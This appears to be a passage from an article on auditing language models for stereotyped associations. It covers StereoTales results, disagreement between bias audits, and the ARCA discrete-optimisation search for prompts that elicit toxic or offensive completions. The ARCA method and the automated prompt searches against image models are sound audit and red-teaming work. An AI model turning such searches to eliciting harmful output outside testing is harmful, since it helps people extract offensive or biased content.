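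The study found 1,580 associations, which 247 people in the UK were asked to rate. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and about 200 harmless ones. In stories by 12 models, Jewish characters worked in finance disproportionately often, and in stories by 10 models, characters with high incomes were disproportionately often Jewish. These two directions of one stereotype come from different sets of stories, unlike the two lifts in the table of nationalities, because the prompt specifies the religion in one set and the income in the other.

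A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models probably inherited them from shared training data and similar post-training. This is plausible, but they did not count anything in the training data, and overlap alone can't distinguish the effect of shared data from that of similar post-training. The same three models extracted the attributes from every story, so a systematic extraction error could produce some of the overlap. However, manual checks in English and French found few invented attributes. A proper test would run the same stories on models with public training data and check whether co-occurrence counts predict which associations are shared.

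About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two languages, so an auditor who inverts only English tokens could easily miss them.

### What would count as a value?

A value, in the ordinary sense, guides judgements and choices in many situations. But a high probability of " Ruritanians" after "lazy ungrateful" may show only that the model can predict what prejudiced people write, much as someone can finish an insulting proverb without agreeing with it.

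When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to rate how harmful the associations were, the models rated many of the stereotypes in their own stories as harmful. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of the human raters, but they rated stereotypes about education, income and religion as less harmful than the human raters did. The models' ratings would therefore not be a reliable guide to their values even if we took them at face value.

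The bias a model shows when choosing between people can differ from the bias in its descriptions of them. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, with ten audit methods. Positive gender-bias scores meant favouring men or following the stereotype. The average score was +0.57 when the models described imaginary people, but −0.37 when they chose between equally qualified job candidates. In a similar test of social class, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions, while their descriptions still leaned slightly towards the stereotype.

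It is hard to say which of these results would reflect the models' real values. Someone who claims that a model values a stereotype should at least show that the stereotype appears in the model's descriptions, judgements and choices, and that it remains when the wording changes. An inversion probe tests none of this. It also cannot record a refusal, because it scores a single token. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every hiring question about gender. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, since a refusal is neither a biased answer nor a neutral one.

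### Associations nobody thought to test

The main advantage of inversion is that the auditor does not need to know in advance which associations to look for. *StereoTales* can only find links between the attributes on its list, whereas a search over the whole vocabulary could find a link to almost any word.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built an audit on this idea. Their method, ARCA, changes the prompt x and the output o together, one token at a time, to maximise

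φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The auditor chooses φ to describe the kind of failure, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic output, and the search finds words that fit it. The search can also hold the output fixed, as an inversion probe does. When the fixed outputs were the names of the 100 US senators, ARCA found a working prompt for GPT-2 in 72% of attempts on average.

One of these prompts was "billionaire Senator", which GPT-2 completed with "Bernie Sanders". Jones and colleagues list it among completions that could be offensive in context. But Sanders is known for criticising billionaires, so his name probably appears near the word often, and a collocation profile might well have predicted the result. The completion therefore doesn't show that the model represents him as a billionaire. The auditor could check by asking the model directly about his wealth.

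When Jones and colleagues gave the larger GPT-3 100 of the prompts that had produced toxic comments from GPT-2, its first token matched GPT-2's for half of them, so not all of these prompts depended on quirks of one model. However, many of the raw prompts were gibberish, and the published examples were selected from searches that used a fluency term and fixed openings such as "She said".

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas et al., 2025) shows both the promise of such searches and a common way they fail. The study searched for prompts that made Stable Diffusion draw mostly men or mostly women. With a gradient-based search, 93% to 100% of the prompts indicated the gender, for example through a pronoun or a name, so those prompts revealed nothing about stereotypes.

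Plitsis and colleagues then had a language model write prompts that did not mention gender, while a classifier steered it towards wording that produced more images of one gender. "Artist" produced 58% men, but adding "focusing intently", a phrase hardly anyone would have thought to test, raised this to 79%. The method also found prompts that produced 76% men, on average, from a version of the image model adjusted to remove such biases. As Plitsis and colleagues acknowledge, the language model's own stereotypes may have influenced which words it tried, but the generated images still show what effect those words have.

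### Where the remedy lies

A stereotype that a model inherited from its corpus can harm people as much as one it acquired in some other way. A model can therefore still be harmful when its inversion results match the corpus collocation counts, but the match helps show where to intervene.

If pair counts predict the association, developers can edit or rebalance the training text. Relying on post-training to remove it is risky, because Yahia and colleagues found that the link between corpus co-occurrences and model bias largely survived that stage. If the association comes from wider regularities, deleting the sentences that contain both words will probably leave most of it in place. If it appears under only one random seed, the remedy is to train that model further, and editing the corpus would be wasted effort.

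Instructions can also help, depending on how they are phrased. In *StereoTales*, telling the models to avoid stereotypical depictions tended to reduce harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge an inversion result only if the report includes the following:

1. **Search settings.** The exact target token, the model version, the score and every setting that can change the answer, from the prompt's length to the stopping rule.
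2. **Number of runs.** How many searches the auditor ran, how many failed and how often each word appeared. Jones and colleagues ran each search five times, which is enough to estimate a success rate over hundreds of targets but not to say much about one.
3. **Corpus baseline.** Which text the auditor counted and how much of it, the counting window, whether the counts keep word order, and how common the target is.
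4. **Controls.** Results from random models, n-gram models and other seeds, or a statement that the auditor did not run them.
5. **Behaviour in natural sentences.** Results for several wordings, the opposite trait and both directions, followed by the released model's answers to realistic requests, with refusals listed separately.

For a model with secret weights and training data, an outside auditor can usually complete only the last item. The auditor can then report what the model does but not where the association came from.

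For the invented case, an auditor might report that "lazy" appeared in 14 of 50 prompts for " Ruritanians" and in none of those from random models. In natural sentences, "lazy" raised the name's probability by 0.8 bits more than "hardworking" did, compared with the 0.7 bits predicted from corpus counts. The model gave "lazy" a probability of 2% after "Ruritanians are", which matches how often it follows that phrase in the corpus. The model called Ruritanians lazy in three of 2,000 answers to ordinary questions about them. These results would support the first two claims and count against the third. Judging the fourth would require knowing how often the model calls other nationalities lazy, and the results would provide no evidence on the fifth.
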